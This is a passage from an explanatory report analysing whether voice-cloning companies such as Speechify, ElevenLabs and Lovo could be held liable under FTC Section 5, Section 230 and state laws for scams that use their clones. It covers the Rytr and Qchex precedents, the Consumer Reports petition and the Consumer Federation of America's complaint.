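Brookman replies with the case of Qchex, a website that let customers create cheques on any bank account number. Qchex did not take reasonable steps to confirm that customers controlled the accounts, and fraudsters used it to draw cheques on other people's accounts. The FTC sued, and in 2009 it announced that a court had found the company's practices unfair. The case closely resembles voice cloning, because a self-attestation product also lets a customer use something that belongs to a stranger without checking that the stranger agreed. Brookman also cites nearly a hundred data-security cases since 2005 in which the FTC held companies responsible for failing to anticipate attackers. One concerned Verkada, a security-camera company whose customers'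 video feeds were open to intruders.

These precedents establish that a company can act unfairly by making a criminal's work easy, but not that cloning companies have done so. A forged cheque takes money straight from the victim's account, whereas a scammer with a voice clone still has to make the call and persuade someone to pay. The FTC would also need evidence connecting clones from a particular product to actual or likely losses, and the public record rarely shows which tool a scammer used.

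The Consumer Federation of America counts other injuries, including damaged reputations, emotional distress and invasion of privacy. These fall partly on the person whose voice was copied, who may never hear the call.

### Whether people can protect themselves

Most members who described scam calls to Consumer Reports avoided a lasting loss, often by contacting family. Consumer Reports also takes part in Pause Take9, a campaign that urges people to stop for nine seconds before acting on a suspicious message. A company could cite both facts to argue that consumers have a simple way to protect themselves.

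But that defence works best for people who already have doubts. Listeners in the Berkeley experiment mistook most clones for the real speaker, and even a member with long experience in law enforcement was fooled by the call he received. Section 5 requires that people cannot reasonably avoid the injury, not that avoiding it is impossible.

People whose voices scammers copy have even less protection. The Consumer Federation of America points out that they don't use the product and can't stop a stranger from cloning their voices. Keeping every recording of themselves off the internet is too much to expect of anyone with a job or a family. Consumer Reports' case is strongest on this part of the legal test.

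### Whether the benefits outweigh the harm

Defenders of the companies can point to audiobooks, dubbing and restored voices. Brookman answers that cloning tools have "limited positive use cases", but earlier in the same testimony he says they have "many legitimate uses". He also puts the products that Consumer Reports assessed among those likely to be used mostly for harm, though the test provided no evidence for that.

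His case depends on what customers would lose if a company added a consent check, not on this claim. Most would lose only the time it takes to read a few sentences aloud. Descript required a recorded consent statement while offering clones free, so the cost can hardly be prohibitive.

Brookman stresses that Section 5 requires companies to take measures that cost less than the injury those measures would prevent. It does not make them liable for every crime committed with their products. He accepts that this calculation is hard for a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, which people can abuse in many ways. But a cloning product has one obvious abuse, and the precaution against it is well known.

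The legal case is weakest on how much injury a consent check would prevent. If most scammers switched to free software, even small drawbacks could outweigh the benefit, and one drawback is that checks shut out people who can no longer speak. The FTC would need better evidence of the benefit than anyone has published.

### The FTC's change of mind on AI tools

The argument became harder to win at the federal level in December 2025, when the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could produce unlimited customer reviews from a little generic input. In 2024 the agency had accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. The original order barred Rytr from selling any review generator for 20 years, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Consumer Reports had supported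 the order, and Brookman had compared the cloning products with Rytr's.

The FTC concluded in its *Rytr Order* that the service had not violated Section 5 and that the earlier order unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency reasoned, in a passage quoted in Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), that a ban on products with "conceivable illegal uses" would also cover an endless variety of innocent ones.

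Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the Rytr case when the agency brought it. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, he and another commissioner objected that the FTC had described potential injury without alleging that Rytr had actually injured anyone, and that it had not properly weighed the product's benefits. A case against a voice-cloning company would face both objections today.

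The FTC still accepts that a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception in some circumstances. Reed Smith lists three: the supplier provides deceptive marketing material, the product is inherently deceptive, or the supplier knows or has reason to know that the customer will use it to violate Section 5. Voice-cloning companies do not write the scammers' scripts, and their products have honest uses, so a case against them would probably depend on what they knew or had reason to know.

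The Consumer Reports paper, as Claburn quotes it, noted that PlayHT had listed pranks as a use in a blog post. Speechify had suggested prank phone calls, telling readers there was "no better way to prank your friends" than to pretend to be someone else. A prank call works only if the listener believes the voice, at least for a moment, so neither company can plausibly claim that it never expected customers to deceive listeners.

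A prank differs from fraud, however, because the friend usually learns the truth within minutes and loses no money. The blog posts are good evidence that the companies expected impersonation, but weak evidence that they knew a given customer would steal. A company that asks only for an email address will seldom know anything about a given customer. If liability requires knowing that a particular customer would steal, the companies that ask the fewest questions are the least likely to be liable, unless regulators treat ignored warnings as a "reason to know".

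The Rytr decision leaves the legal question open. It reflects the view of the present commissioners, who adopted it 2–0 with Rytr's consent, and no court reviewed it. The Qchex ruling also still stands. The FTC has also alleged that SpyFone sold secret monitoring products without taking reasonable steps to ensure that customers used them lawfully, which is close to Consumer Reports' theory. State attorneys general enforce their own consumer laws and need not follow the FTC's view.

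Even a successful Section 5 case might not compensate anyone. Brookman told the Senate that the FTC cannot obtain penalties for most violations of Section 5, and that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed its power to recover victims' money in many cases. The agency had 1,221 staff for both consumer protection and competition, down from 1,746 in 1979.

### What the impersonation rules cover

An FTC rule has also prohibited scammers from posing as governments or businesses since 1 April 2024. The rule does not cover impersonating private individuals, such as somebody's grandson.

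The agency proposed to close that gap on 1 March 2024, the day it published the final rule. Its notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), set out the individual impersonation rule, which would also ban impersonating private persons. In its announcement, the FTC gave AI-generated deepfakes as one reason for the proposal.

A second change in the proposal matters more to cloning companies because, as the FTC later described it, the rule would extend liability to anyone who provides goods or services with knowledge or reason to know that a customer will use them for impersonation. That could cover a company whose clones scammers use to pose as relatives, bank staff or officials, but it would not require the company to check for consent. The FTC would still have to prove what the company knew or should have known, as in the third situation that it accepted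 in the Rytr order.

In December 2024 the FTC gave notice of an informal hearing on the proposal, but it has not finished the rule. In March 2025 Claburn saw no sign of further progress. The agency's more recent work on impersonation appears to focus on fake websites and social media accounts that pose as governments or businesses. It invited comments on planned rules against them until 30 November 2026, according to a summary in PRIA's *FTC Keeps Mail Scams in Check with Rule Renewal*. The summary mentions search engines and social media sites, but not private persons or voice cloning.

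### The petition and the senator's letters

Consumer Reports took its findings to regulators the month it published them. Its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) called on the FTC to finalise the individual impersonation rule, keep enough staff to investigate the cloning companies, and hold companies accountable when they "knowingly facilitate fraud". It also asked state attorneys general to investigate the six products under state law. Gedye thought the states were more likely to act, given the Trump administration's efforts to dismantle regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

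Consumer Reports delivered the petition in August 2025 with more than 75,000 signatures. Its *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* asked the agency to use Section 5 against companies that facilitate voice-cloning scams. It also asked the FTC to "recommence" work on the individual rule. The March text had asked the agency to finalise that rule, so Consumer Reports evidently believed that work had stopped. Gedye added a national security argument because someone had recently impersonated Marco Rubio, the secretary of state.

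In April 2026 Senator Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED, an online video editor that was not in the test. In her letter to ElevenLabs, which the committee published, she cites the Consumer Reports findings as evidence that companies could do more. She requests information in the letter but does not accuse ElevenLabs of breaking the law.

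Several of her questions concern what a company knows. She asked whether ElevenLabs detects customers who pose as bank or government officials, whether customers must explain why they want a clone, and what share of attempts to copy protected public figures it blocks. She also asked whether its contracts specify who is liable for misuse. Such a contract can divide the costs between a company and its customer, but it can't stop a regulator from pursuing the company. Full answers would help regulators judge the risk, but they could also become evidence of what the company knew, so a cautious company has a reason to reply in general terms.

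### The complaint against Speechify

In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America went further with a complaint accusing one company, Speechify, of specific violations. These are allegations, not findings by a regulator.

The federation applies the three-part unfairness test much as Brookman does. It alleges that Speechify exposes people to fraud and impersonation because it verifies neither its customers' identity nor the speaker's consent, that the people cloned cannot prevent this, and that better checks are affordable. It adds that the paywall is a poor barrier because its testers could take a voice cloned on the paid Studio product and use it in Speechify's free reading app.

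Under Section 5, a company deceives consumers if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. The federation alleges that Speechify does this because its consent box and script both create a false impression of security. The claim is more convincing for the script, since people asked to read a set text may well assume that the software checks their words against it. A box that asks customers to declare their rights makes it fairly plain that the company is relying on their word.

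Another difficulty with both claims is that Speechify shows the box and the script to its customers, not to the strangers who are most at risk. The federation answers that customers might avoid the product if they knew how little the safeguards did. That may be true of some, but using a product they would otherwise have avoided is a much smaller harm than losing their savings would be to a stranger.

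The deception claims may still suit the current FTC better. Inside Privacy interprets the Rytr decision as a sign that Ferguson wants to use the agency's established authority over deception to police AI companies, for example when they misrepresent what their products can do. A safeguard that doesn't work is easier to treat as misrepresentation than a missing one.

The federation also alleges that Speechify's conduct contradicts its own terms, which forbid misleading clones made without the speaker's explicit consent. Speechify promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator" on its blog, suggested using it for pranks, and offered the voice in its app as "Mr. President". The federation found no sign that Obama had licensed his voice. Speechify also advertised that customers could "clone anyone's voice in seconds".

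The complaint relies on the 2025 Consumer Reports investigation to show that Speechify knew of the problem. Consumer Reports had questioned the company and then named it in a published paper, so the federation argues that Speechify was on notice that self-attestation was inadequate, whether or not it replied. The investigation is good evidence that Speechify had heard the criticism, but it does not prove that the criticism was legally correct or that Speechify had reason to suspect any particular customer. Proof of notice would be more useful in an unfairness case, where it would make sixteen months without a working check in Studio harder to excuse.

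Speechify's terms suggest a possible defence, because they make customers responsible for complying with the rules and state that the company does not systematically review uploads. The federation treats these statements as an admission that nobody enforces the rules.

The complaint also objects to Speechify's refund policy, a separate matter that has no bearing on consent.

### Whether Section 230 protects a cloning company

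Speechify could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability as the publisher of content that someone else provides. The law protects a video site, for instance, when a user uploads something defamatory. It does not protect a company responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the content.

The Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230 immunity does not cover Speechify because its software generates new audio from the customer's short voice sample and text. The complaint cites a 2008 appeals court decision against Roommates.com, a housing site that made users state discriminatory preferences through drop-down menus. The court held that the site had materially contributed to the illegal content and so could not claim immunity for it.

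The federation has the stronger argument, although it is untested for voice clones. Speechify could reply that the comparison works in its favour, because Roommates.com required the unlawful answers, while Speechify lets customers type anything and the lie in a scam call comes from the customer. But the lie is believable only because of the familiar voice, which Speechify's software produces.

The federation's second argument objects to Speechify's decision to sell cloning without a consent check, which doesn't depend on who wrote the content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same appeals court allowed a claim that a Snapchat filter displaying users' speed had encouraged dangerous driving, because the claim concerned the product's design. These precedents come from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, and courts in Pennsylvania or Tennessee would not have to follow them.

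### State laws and the bill in Congress

The federation asked three states to consider their own laws on digital imitations:

- Pennsylvania penalises the creation and distribution of a "forged digital likeness" without the person's consent, with heavier penalties for fraud.
- Tennessee's ELVIS Act makes people liable if they make someone's voice available to the public knowing that the use is unauthorised. It protects everyone, not only celebrities.
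- Washington prohibits the knowing distribution of a deceptive likeness with intent to defraud, harass or pursue another unlawful purpose.

These laws apply more readily to a scammer than to a cloning company. In a typical scam, the customer chooses the voice and distributes the recording, and Speechify may not know that the speaker objected. Washington's intent requirement would be especially hard to meet. A claim over the Obama product would be stronger because Speechify allegedly chose that voice and offered it to the public itself.

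The voice actors' lawsuit against Lovo differs from the Consumer Reports findings in the same way. The actors sued over voices that Lovo itself sold, so their case depends on whether Lovo had permission. Consumer Reports criticised Lovo for failing to test whether its customers had permission. The actors could win or lose without the court deciding whether Lovo must check every clone a customer makes or may lawfully rely on self-attestation.

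As the federation describes them, none of the three state laws requires a company to confirm consent before it clones a voice. The California law that Brookman cites requires AI companies to provide detection tools and embed hidden markers in synthetic content, but it doesn't require them to confirm consent either.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would prohibit digital replicas made without the subject's permission and require platforms to remove them when notified. Brookman welcomed the idea but criticised the version before the Senate in May 2025 because it largely exempted the developers of cloning tools and overrode many state laws. That version could strengthen people's claims against whoever misused their voice while weakening their claims against the company that made the clone.
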